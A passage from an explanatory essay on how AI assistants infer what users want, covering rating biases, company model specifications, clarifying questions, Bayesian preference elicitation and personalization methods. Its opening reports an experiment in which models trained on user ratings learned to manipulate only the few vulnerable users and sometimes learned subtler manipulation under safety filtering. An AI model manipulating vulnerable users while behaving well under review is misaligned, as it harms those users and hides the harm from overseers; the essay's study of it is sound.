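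They then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise these users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with the rest.

This follows from the incentives. Suppose manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.3. A model that treated everyone alike would lose by manipulating people, because the average rating would change by

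$$0.02\times0.5-0.98\times0.3=-0.284.$$

If the conversation reveals who is vulnerable, the model can manipulate only those users and gain $0.02\times0.5=0.01$. The gain is tiny, but no lower ratings offset it. A model would use the same skill to give novices a plain explanation of inflation and experts a technical one. Better information about users therefore makes a model more useful or more dangerous, depending on what its developers reward.

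Selective manipulation is also hard to detect. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and Carroll tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad conversations during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

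The experiments show that an assistant can get a high average rating while seriously harming a few users, and that a developer shouldn't expect to see the harm in the average. They don't show how often deployed assistants manipulate people, because the users were simulated and the experiments rewarded user approval far more directly than a company that combined many signals would.

### Other measures of usefulness

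Companies can observe much more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each common measure captures something that matters to users but can also give a good result for the wrong reason.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | Whether the user liked the answer | Mistakes the user can't see, later effects, people who don't rate |
| Repeat use | Whether people come back | Whether they come back out of benefit, habit or lack of choice |
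| Edits kept | How much of the model's work the user kept | Faults nobody noticed, and whether the user learned anything |
| Goal achieved | Whether the user got the result they wanted | What they could have done without the model, and harm to other goals |
| Willingness to pay | How much the user values the service | Differences in income, and benefits or harms the user doesn't know about |
| Judgement on later reflection | Whether the user still thinks it helped | Forgotten conversations, and opinions the model itself has changed |

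Another problem is that few users leave ratings, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, but only 1% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 4% of dissatisfied ones. Half the ratings will then be negative. A company could correct for this if it knew the two rates, but it can't observe the satisfaction of users who don't leave ratings.

Repeat use can be measured without asking users to click a rating button, but it is an ambiguous sign of usefulness. A user might return to an assistant every day because it solves their problems, or because it leaves them partly unsolved. A student who finally understands inflation may have no reason to ask again, and a company that rewarded return visits would count that student as a failure.

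For writing and code, users' edits are more informative than their ratings. If a user keeps 95% of a draft, it probably saved them some work. The developers in METR's study knew their projects well enough to reject most suggestions. But a user who accepts everything may do so because the work is excellent or because they can't judge it, and the record of edits doesn't show which.

Comparisons often don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Willingness to pay could measure this, but $20 means much less to a well-paid economist than to a student. If the economist would pay $50 for the technical answer and the student $5 for the plain one, the economist doesn't necessarily need help ten times as much.

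The most direct evidence of usefulness is whether people achieve their goals, especially in a trial with a comparison group, like the medical trial described earlier. This evidence suits tasks with a clear end, such as writing a working program or passing an exam, but is harder to apply to a conversation about whether to leave a job. A user's later judgement can cover such cases and reflect consequences that nobody foresaw. But these judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and a person who took a model's bad advice might keep defending the decision.

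None of the measures on the list is reliable enough to use alone, but they tend to fail in different ways, so a disagreement between two of them is a useful warning. In OpenAI's case, users' clicks conflicted with testers' impressions. Similarly, a student might rate an essay highly tonight but regret using it after next month's exam. Asking the student to rate it again then would reveal the disagreement.

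### What users say they want from AI

Companies can also ask people what they want from AI in general. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with Claude users in December 2025. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in 70 languages over seven days. The interviewer asked people what they wanted from AI, whether AI had provided it and what they feared. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

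The largest category of hopes for AI, professional excellence, accounted for only 19% of people, according to the summary in daily.dev's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Help with managing life and personal transformation followed at 14% each. About 81% said AI had already taken some steps towards what they hoped for. One freelancer in the United States said Claude had pieced together a medical history and led to a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones.

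Most of these hopes concern what happens after the conversation, so a thumbs-up for one answer is weak evidence that someone is managing their life better. People also described benefits with related risks. They valued learning but feared losing the ability to think for themselves, and they valued emotional support but feared depending on it. A rating can't show whether a particular answer brought the benefit or the harm.

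The survey included only Claude users who were willing to talk to an AI interviewer, so it left out people who had given up on AI or never wanted it. The 81% figure would therefore almost certainly be lower for the general public. In a separate survey of Americans, Anthropic found that people were eager for AI's promised benefits but feared disruption and wanted AI companies to be accountable. Even a perfectly representative survey would have limits, since a model can't work out why a particular person asked about inflation from the fact that 19% of people want to do better at work.

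### Preferences, interests and paternalism

If clicks, choices and later judgements can disagree, a developer has to decide which of them an assistant should serve. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and others, argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong target, because people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. If so, a model that changes what people want and then gives it to them has satisfied their preferences without necessarily doing them any good.

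The paper also questions whether one number can represent everything a person values. The student with an essay due tomorrow may care about both finishing on time and understanding economics, but have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Assigning the finished essay a single utility would mean making up such a rate. The paper proposes aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would then follow the standards of its role as well as the user's wishes, as a good doctor or teacher does.

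One objection is that somebody has to decide what those standards require in a particular case, and an assistant that does so against the user's wishes is treating an adult like a child. The user usually knows more about their own life, and a company that claims to know their "real" interests may be serving its own interests. A teacher's role might justify refusing to write a student's essay, but an assistant doesn't know whether the user is a student or a journalist who needs three paragraphs.

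This objection is strongest when the user understands the choice and bears most of the consequences. It is weaker when the model has shaped the user's preference or the user is missing an important fact. In those cases, the model can supply the fact and let the user decide, which is roughly the position both OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their models

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a long document describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* dates from January 2026, and OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October. They agree on much of what it means to help someone, but they give different reasons for it.

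Claude's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, says that helpfulness isn't the same as following instructions naively or pleasing the user. Claude should consider what a person is asking for, what they ultimately want to achieve and which unstated standards they would expect an answer to meet. If someone asks for "a word that means happy", Claude should probably offer several. If someone asks it to fix one bug, it should mention, but needn't fix, any others it notices, since the person presumably wants the whole program to work. It also shouldn't switch to another programming language.

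The current Model Spec is built around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need to do more than interpret specific instructions. Its new guidance covers how to use earlier conversations and other context as evidence of what someone wants. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to what people prefer, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. But under the Model Spec, the model should not take one side of a question merely because the user seems to want to hear it.

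| | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate request | Read it neither too literally nor too liberally | Follow both its wording and its purpose |
| Deeper goals | Work out the likely goal, and ask when it is truly unclear | Use context, and check when the user might not endorse the request on reflection |
| Autonomy | Voice disagreement, then respect the user's decision about their own affairs | Help people reflect, but never treat a predicted decision as one they have made |
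| Wellbeing | Give weight to long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | Point out overlooked consequences and attend to people's circumstances |

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on autonomy, which warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is no help in situations the user didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. GPT can suggest that a user may regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't refuse to send the email because it predicts that they will. Similarly, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to say why it disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, and then try to fix it that way.

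Anthropic goes further than OpenAI on wellbeing. It notes that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms them in the long term, and it wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a friend who adds something to their lives. Relying on Claude is fine if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude needn't teach them unless they have said they want to improve. By this standard, Claude could write the student's three paragraphs unless the student had mentioned wanting to understand the subject.

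The companies differ more deeply in what they want their models to care about. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to help people because it cares about them, and they generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. OpenAI said in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. It wants its models to follow a chain of command that puts the company's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened this contrast. He also complains that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

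Both documents describe aims. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic admits something similar about Claude, and its figures for conversations about relationships and spirituality show how large the gap between aims and behavior can be.

Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so in the constitution Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining all the people who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. They offer this mainly as a way to think about harm. Suppose 999 of 1,000 senders would each gain 1 unit of benefit from an answer, and the other would use it to do 100 units of harm. Answering is better overall. If the harm were 5,000 units, it would be better to refuse everyone.

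The same exercise works for usefulness. Let $p(u\mid x)$ be the share of people sending message $x$ who are of type $u$. The best single answer is the one that maximises

$$\sum_u p(u\mid x)\,U(y;u).$$

Under this rule, a model chooses an answer by its value to the people who might have sent the message, whereas a base model imitates the people who might have written a reply. For "Explain inflation", the rule selects the mixed explanation, even though few writers in the training documents would have given it. To apply the rule, a model needs a fair idea of who sends such messages and what each of them would find useful. Every sender still gets the same answer, although novices would be slightly better off with the plain one.

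## Can a model find out what a user wants by asking?

Novices and experts may both type "Explain inflation", so a model can first ask whether the user has studied economics. In experiments, models that questioned people for a few minutes predicted their preferences at least as well as models that read people's own written descriptions of them. But many models guess when they should ask, and they make poor use of details that users give over several messages. Some questions also aren't worth the user's time.

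### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often begin with a vague request and add details as they go. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle this by splitting complete benchmark instructions into small pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asked how much profit a friend called Josh had made from selling his home, then gave the price he paid, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in later messages.

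The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and summaries. On average, they scored 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 46 out of 100 on database queries and from 92 to 71 on maths. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording did little harm.

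The models' consistency fell more than their capability. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs scored about 16% lower than before, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. A user with a bad result could do much better by starting again.

Models probably do worse when details arrive in pieces partly because they answer too early. On the maths and coding tasks, models that first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of a conversation averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. The early answerers did worse even though they could make more attempts and the researchers counted only the best one. This is a correlation, and the problems that models answer early may be harder. But another test also suggests that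 earlier attempts make later answers worse. Across four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59 when the details arrived in pieces and 77 when the simulated user restated them all at the end. It averaged 91 when it received the same details as a list in a new conversation.

When GPT-4o's instructions said that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose by only about one point. However, the simulated user in this experiment kept revealing details whatever the model said, so the results mostly show how badly models use information that arrives late. A model that asks good questions would still have to use such information.

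Newer models have improved only somewhat. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests in early 2026 and found a 33% loss in accuracy, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight models on 414 tasks adapted from the earlier study. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several.

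Some of those eight models are small and old, but GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 also fell from 94% to 43% and 42% on database queries. On code they did much better, with Luna falling from 96% to 93% and Sonnet 5 from 97% to 88%. (Seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on the split database tasks, so something about those tasks or their marking may be holding down the scores.)

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when users think aloud. In one task, a user buying four bags suggests two instead, then decides to keep four. When users raised and then rejected a change like this, accuracy fell by another 8 points on average, apparently because the models acted as if the rejected idea still applied. Even two messages clarifying an existing requirement lowered it by 4 points. A longer conversation can therefore make an answer worse.

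### Preferences that users only hint at

Some users don't say what they want unless asked. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle this, with GPT-4o playing a user who is planning a trip. The user might request a flight and a hotel without giving any preferences. If the model being tested asks a relevant question, the user hints at the answer. A user who wants a direct flight, for example, might mention a packed schedule and a wish to spend less time in transit. The user also volunteers a hint if the conversation goes several turns without progress. The model can search a database of options before it recommends one for each part of the trip.

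On average, the 11 models gave answers that fitted everything the user wanted only 20% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences, but it found only 26% of the user's preferences by asking, and another 8% through hints the user volunteered. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

The researchers also let models recommend several options for each part of the trip and scored only the best one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1, even though the share of preferences it uncovered fell from 27% to 15%. It probably scored higher by covering more possibilities, which can be a reasonable substitute for asking. But the score doesn't include the user's work of going through the list.

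### Questions that a model writes itself

Asking works better when the model has a clear instruction to find out about the person first. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call their version of this generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model asks questions one at a time, taking earlier replies into account, then uses the whole exchange to predict what the person would choose. They compared three forms of question. The table gives examples of these about inflation.

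| Form | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A case to judge | "Would you want an explanation that starts with the price of groceries?" | React to something concrete |
| Yes or no | "Have you studied economics?" | Give a short reply |
| Open-ended | "What do you need the explanation for?" | Put a need into words |

The researchers chose three tasks on which people differ: predicting which online articles a person would want to read, when they would think it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text they would accept as email addresses.

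Each of the 388 participants had up to five minutes to convey their preferences. Some answered questions from GPT-4, while others wrote a description that served as a prompt. For the article task, two further groups marked real articles as interesting or not. Everyone then judged a set of test cases, such as 16 new articles, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements. If GPT-4 gave a 0.8 probability to "yes" and the person said "yes", it scored 0.8. The researchers measured how this score improved minute by minute, so a method that raised it quickly did better than one that reached the same level later.

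Open-ended questions led to better predictions than written descriptions for articles and email addresses, and to predictions about as good for the moral task. They also led to better predictions than having participants mark real articles. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description. They found yes-or-no questions and cases to judge particularly easy, more so than the open-ended questions, which gave the best predictions.

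Part of the advantage was speed, since by the end of the five minutes the differences between methods were mostly not statistically significant. Extra questions also seemed to add little after a certain point. Li and colleagues tested only predictions of yes-or-no judgements, such as whether someone would like an article, which doesn't show that a model can write an explanation that person would find useful.

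### Choosing the most informative question

In GATE, the language model decides what to ask without calculating how much it would learn. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) add that calculation in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. Their system, OPEN, assigns probabilities to what the user might want and updates them after each reply.

To recommend news articles, OPEN first has GPT-4 list ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science. It represents a person's preferences as weights $\theta$, one for each feature, and an article's utility is the weighted sum of its features. Before asking any questions, OPEN sets a prior over the weights, $p(\theta)$, that allows people to differ more on the features GPT-4 ranks as more important.

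Each question offers two options with two features each, which makes 990 possible pairs. OPEN measures its uncertainty about the user by entropy, $H$, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A reply $y$ to question $q$ reduces this uncertainty by $H[\theta]-H[\theta\mid y,q]$. Since the reply isn't known in advance, OPEN averages over the possible replies to get the expected information gain:

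$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q)\,\bigl(H[\theta]-H[\theta\mid y,q]\bigr).$$

It picks the question with the highest value, and GPT-4 puts that question into ordinary language. The reply then changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule,

$$p(\theta\mid y,q)\propto p(y\mid q,\theta)\,p(\theta),$$

where the Bradley-Terry model supplies $p(y\mid q,\theta)$. In practice, OPEN keeps a collection of imagined users and gives more weight to those who would probably have made the same choice.

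In the inflation example, the prior is 60% novice and 40% expert, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Suppose the model asks about the user's background and the reply indicates the correct type 90% of the time. Novices who give a "novice" reply make up $0.6\times0.9=54\%$ of all users, and experts who give one make up $0.4\times0.1=4\%$. After such a reply, the chance that the user is a novice is $0.54/0.58\approx93\%$. After an "expert" reply, the chance that the user is an expert is $0.36/0.42\approx86\%$. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.46 bits, so asking reduces uncertainty by about 0.51 bits.

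Acting on the user's reply raises average utility from 0.80 to 0.85, the same gain as from the 90% accurate guess earlier. Knowing for certain what the user wants would raise it to 0.94.

The table compares this question with others the model could ask. In each comparison question, the model shows the user two of the explanations and asks which is better. The user is assumed to choose as consistently as in the earlier example ($\beta=4.6$).

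| What the model asks | Information gained (bits) | Average utility of the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.80 |
| Background, with 80% accurate replies | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Plain or mixed? | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Mixed or technical? | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Background, with 90% accurate replies | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Plain or technical? | 0.86 | 0.93 |

OPEN would choose the last question, because novices and experts disagree most strongly about those two answers. But a question can give information without being useful. The question with 80% accurate replies gives 0.27 bits, yet like the 80% accurate guess earlier, it doesn't change which answer is best.

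Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on news recommendations, with about 40 people for each method. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than comparison questions that GPT-4 chose by itself. Given the same replies, OPEN also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. People did significantly worse when they saw raw lists of features instead of questions in ordinary language, so both the language model's wording and the mathematics mattered.

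It is less clear how OPEN compares with free conversation. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than asking users to choose between two options. OPEN still did best overall when it made its own predictions, but it can't use free-text replies. An economist could write "I teach this, and I need a definition for my lecture notes", and a model would learn more from that than from a choice between two options.

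### When a question is worth asking

The question with 90% accurate replies raises average utility by 0.05, so it is worth asking only if the burden on the user is less than 0.05. That burden includes the time to read and reply, the interruption, and any accuracy lost because the conversation is longer. Asking the user to compare two full explanations gives more information, but the user has to read both. The burden per answer would be lower if the model reused the reply in later conversations.

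Experts also get most of the benefit, while novices rise only from 0.80 to 0.81. If we subtract 0.03 for having to answer the question, users are still better off on average, but novices end up with 0.78, slightly less than if the model hadn't asked.

Models sometimes ask users too many questions and sometimes too few. *LHAW* (2026) used a language model to judge the questions that AI agents asked a simulated user during long tasks with missing details. GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models most often asked too little, in 31%. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one. Across all the models, agents were judged to have asked too little in 26% of trials, but in 48% of the trials where they failed the task.

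A model can also ask many questions and learn almost nothing. In one conversation from the GATE study, a person told Mixtral, an open model, that they liked post-apocalyptic fiction. More than ten questions later, Mixtral was still asking about it. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral next asked about how running builds resilience in difficult times.

For "Explain inflation", a model could spare the user most of the trouble of a clarifying question by giving the mixed answer immediately and offering a simpler or more technical one. An unsuitable first answer does little harm here, and the user can ignore the offer. Asking first makes more sense when an answer takes a lot of work to produce or an action is hard to undo, such as booking a flight.

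### Training models to ask

Standard post-training can discourage questions. If a rater scores one reply at a time, "Have you studied economics?" explains nothing about inflation and will probably lose to a mediocre explanation. To avoid this, the reward must include what happens later:

$$R(\text{reply})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{utility of the final answer}-\text{cost to the user of later messages}\bigr].$$

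In the inflation example, giving the mixed answer earns 0.80, while asking earns 0.85 minus the cost of the question.

STaR-GATE, a method from 2024, trains a language model to question a simulated user. A second model plays the user, working from a profile that the first model can't see. Another model, which can see the profile, writes an ideal answer, and training reinforces questions that make the first model more likely to produce that answer. CollabLLM, from 2025, simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards replies that lead to a good result without wasting the user's time.

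Looking several turns ahead matters because two questions can be useful together even when neither helps on its own. Suppose a model can ask two questions whose replies are each 80% accurate, with independent errors. It can then give the plain answer if both replies indicate a novice, the technical answer if both indicate an expert, and the mixed answer if they disagree, which raises average utility to 0.86. A reward based only on the benefit of the next question would never encourage the model to ask the first one.

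Training a model to ask at the right time doesn't ensure that it uses the reply well. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) fine-tuned two models on conversations about financial documents, some with ambiguous questions. The models became much better at deciding when to ask, but answering well after the clarification remained at least as large a problem.

Chen and colleagues trained models to use details spread over a conversation. One copy of a model received the full conversation, including any rejected ideas, while a frozen copy received only the final requirements in a single message. Training moved the first copy's probabilities towards the second's, which raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across four models. The method doesn't teach a model what to ask, so it would complement the other methods.

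Belinda Li presents these problems as one line of research in *Solving the Specification Problem through Interaction*, an invited talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. The research starts with training models to ask targeted questions, which Li says works better than fixed prompts or surveys. The next step is to give models an explicit Bayesian model of the user. The QuestBench benchmark then tests their questions in controlled settings. The aim is for a model to recognise what it doesn't know and find it out through conversation.

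### Comparing finished answers

Users may find it easier to recognise a good answer than to describe one. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that uses this. The system writes a varied pool of answers to one request, shows the user two at a time and asks which is better. The language model needs no retraining.

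UserAlign represents each answer as a list of numbers and uses the user's choices to estimate how much weight each number should get. It then presents the user with two answers to compare, the one with the highest estimated utility and the one that could beat it by the largest margin under any weights that still fit the user's choices. It stops when that margin is small enough.

To ask fewer questions, UserAlign assumes that users never make mistakes, so each choice rules out every set of weights that would have predicted the opposite choice. This narrows the possibilities quickly, but one mistaken choice can rule out the user's real preferences.

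The researchers recruited 960 people to compare the answer UserAlign selected with the model's default answer, both on food questions, such as what to cook for dinner, and on image requests. On food questions, participants following their own tastes preferred UserAlign's choice 79% of the time after comparing five pairs of answers and 86% after ten. When the system chose the pairs at random, the figures were 73% and 77%. An answer picked at random from the pool beat the default only 44% of the time, so variety alone didn't explain the gain.

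When people chose images by their own tastes, the method had a small advantage over random pairs, at 82% against 79% after 20 comparisons. The win rates may also be somewhat inflated, since participants had probably already seen the selected answer and chosen it over others. Ten comparisons also require a lot of reading for one dinner suggestion. The method seems better suited to things people can judge at a glance, or to choices that matter enough to justify the effort.

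### When users don't know what they want

Questions are of limited use if people can't describe their own preferences. An earlier version of the GATE paper, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), describes a participant in the email task who wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. On this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than without them, though this may have been chance.

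A more capable model won't necessarily correct such mistakes. Another participant said that an address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4 predicted the acceptance, but GPT-4o predicted a refusal because it gave more weight to the participant's mistaken reply.

Handa and colleagues found a similar problem with news articles. When people ranked the features by importance, their rankings predicted their choices poorly, and the weights OPEN had learned from their choices worked better. People may know that they care about both science and politics without knowing how much of one they would give up for the other.

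Users may also wrongly believe that a model has learned their preferences. In the OPEN study, people who answered comparison questions written by GPT-4 at first felt the questions had covered their preferences well. After seeing the test articles, they rated the coverage much lower, and GPT-4's predictions had been no more accurate than with other methods. A user's satisfaction with the questions is therefore weak evidence that they were the right questions.

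Asking can still help. Participants in the GATE study said that the model's questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of, and people can make comparisons without explaining themselves. Li and colleagues found no sign that the questions also steered people towards particular preferences, since people who had answered them judged the test cases much as others did.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

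Much of this evidence comes from language models simulating users, because thousands of conversations with people would be slow and expensive. Researchers can check that a simulated user follows its instructions. Laban and colleagues, for example, found that their simulated user fully revealed a single piece of information about 96% of the time. Such checks don't show whether real people behave the same way.

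Laban and colleagues think the losses would be greater with real people, because their simulated user had a precise goal, revealed its whole request by the end, and never gave up in frustration or misunderstood a term. That seems likely for people who leave out essential details. But people also notice mistakes, as users of the weaker model in ChatBench often did, while the simulated user seldom corrected the assistant.

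Comparisons of simulated users with real people give mixed results. In the GATE preprint, GPT-4 played imaginary people based on short descriptions. It simulated people well on articles and email addresses, but not on the moral questions. In the medical trial described earlier, simulated patients predicted poorly how real people did. UserAlign beat random comparisons with both simulated and real users. A simulator can therefore rank two methods correctly without showing how much either would help a person.

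UserAlign's trial also suggests why simulated users may be easier to satisfy than real ones. Half the participants acted out a short written persona, as a simulator does, while the others followed their own tastes. After all the comparisons, the people playing personas preferred UserAlign's choice 89% of the time for food and 90% for images, compared with 86% and 82% for the others. The difference for food is small enough to be chance, though it is in the same direction as the difference for images. A persona of a few sentences leaves out most of what a real person cares about, so a model trained to satisfy simulated users may learn to stop asking too soon.

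## Can a model learn what a user wants from past behaviour?

An economist who asks an assistant about inflation would rather not describe their background every time. The assistant could learn it from earlier conversations, from the answers the economist chose or from the changes they made to its drafts. These methods are better than a general model at predicting what a particular person will write. It is much less clear that they give people more useful answers, because researchers have mostly tested them on old texts and simulated users. Models also bring up personal facts when they shouldn't.

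### A profile in the prompt

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and adds information about the user to its input. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of this method and introduced a widely used set of tests. The system keeps a profile of things the user has written or approved. It turns each request into a search query, picks the few items in the profile that match best, and adds them to the prompt. If the economist types "Explain inflation", the search might turn up last month's lecture notes on interest rates, which give the model a clue about who is asking.

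A relevant or recent item from a person's profile usually helped more than one picked at random. *Less Is Personal* (2026) takes up to 20 retrieved records and tries to learn the smallest sufficient profile.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use versions of this method. During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each began letting their assistant draw on a user's earlier conversations. ChatGPT also keeps a list of saved facts, which users can read and delete. Claude writes an editable summary of what it has learned and keeps a separate one for each project. This could help the economist who writes lecture notes in one project and a children's book in another. In January 2026 Google began letting some subscribers connect Gemini to their Gmail and photos. All three products let people turn memory off.

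### A set of weights for each user

A reward model can also learn about individuals. Instead of giving an answer one score for everybody, it can calculate a score for user $u$ as

$$r_u(x,y)=w_u\cdot\phi(x,y).$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ lists features of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, such as length and technical depth, and $w_u$ lists how much user $u$ values each one. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The features are the same for everyone, so the system only has to learn a short list of weights for each new user.

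Each time the user chooses between two answers, the system adjusts the weights:

$$w_u \leftarrow w_u+\eta\,(1-P)\,\bigl[\phi(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-\phi(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\bigr].$$

$P$ is the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigned to the user's choice, and $\eta$ is the step size. An unlikely choice therefore changes the weights more than a likely one.

Suppose technical depth is the only feature, with a value of 1 for the technical explanation of inflation and 0 for the plain one. The weight starts at 0 and the step size is 1. Both answers score 0, so the system gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If the user picks the technical answer, the weight becomes $0+1\times(1-0.5)\times(1-0)=0.5$, and the predicted chance of the same choice next time rises to 62%. After five such choices in a row, it would be 83%, and after ten, 91%.

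Published methods can work with a similar number of comparisons. UserAlign, which also estimates a weight for each feature, did well on food questions after five to ten comparisons.

The features limit which preferences the weights can represent. If the mixed explanation has a technical depth of 0.5, its score is always halfway between the other two, so it can never be anyone's clear favourite. To represent a user who likes it best, the system would need another feature, such as whether the answer explains its terms.

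Users could also state the weights themselves. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Their method concentrates training on the weightings the model handles worst, and it took about nine hours of GPU time, less than half as much as any alternative they tested. But the method doesn't infer weights from behaviour, and when participants in the OPEN study ranked features by importance, their rankings predicted their choices poorly. The percentages might be better set from weights learned from users' choices.

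### Small changes to the model

A third method changes the model's internal numbers for each user. Storing a complete model for everyone would be impractical, so developers train a small add-on called an adapter. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique, replaces a table of numbers $W_0$ inside the model with

$$W=W_0+AB,$$

where $W_0$ stays fixed and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. $A$ could have eight columns and $B$ eight rows, which makes 65,536 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many.

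In *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Salemi and Zamani compared adapters with profiles in the prompt, using an 11-billion-parameter model. An adapter takes 55 megabytes, compared with 45 gigabytes for a full copy of the model. Across the seven LaMP tasks, profiles in the prompt improved results by an average of 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and both together by 15.98%.

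Most users had probably written too little to train an adapter well. On five of the seven tasks, adapters tended to help more with longer profiles. Putting profiles in the prompt tended to help less as the profiles grew, apparently because the search had more trouble finding the right items. More text didn't help if it wasn't really the user's own. When adapters made the titles of academic papers worse, nearly all the users affected hadn't been the main author of most papers in their profile.

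Adapters may therefore suit people with long histories. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) tested them on the 100 users with the longest histories, so its results can't show how well they work for new users.

### Learning from a user's edits

People who use an assistant for writing often correct its drafts, and the corrections contain information about what they want. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call their framework for learning from these corrections PRELUDE. Their algorithm, CIPHER, does the following for each new task:

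1. It finds the one or five earlier tasks most similar to the new one.
2. It collects the preferences it inferred from those tasks, such as "bullet points, brief", and combines them into a single description.
3. It adds the description to the prompt and writes a draft.
4. The user edits the draft. The cost is the number of tokens that the user inserted, deleted or replaced.
5. If the user changed very little, CIPHER saves the description it used. Otherwise it asks the language model what preference would explain the edits, and saves that instead.

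The descriptions are in ordinary language, so a user can read and correct them more easily than an adapter or a list of weights.

In the tests, GPT-4 simulated a user whose preferences depended on the type of document. For example, this user preferred encyclopedia articles summarised as bullet points and news reports retold as stories for young children. Over 200 tasks, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with no learning. A system given the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%.

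Systems that inferred a single preference for all types of document did badly. Their summaries needed more editing than those of a system that learned nothing. A profile that simply labels an economist an "expert" has the same problem when the economist is writing for a ten-year-old.

The evidence from people is limited. In 11 of 15 pairs, a majority of the seven evaluators preferred CIPHER's summary to the best competing method's. Three people also edited some summaries, but they followed preferences the researchers had given them. Another weakness, according to *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), is that the assistant's draft can influence the user. Someone might accept a formal email because it is already on the screen, though they would have written a friendlier one. In that paper's version of the test, the user and the assistant do each task separately,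 and the assistant learns from the differences.

### Which words come from the user?

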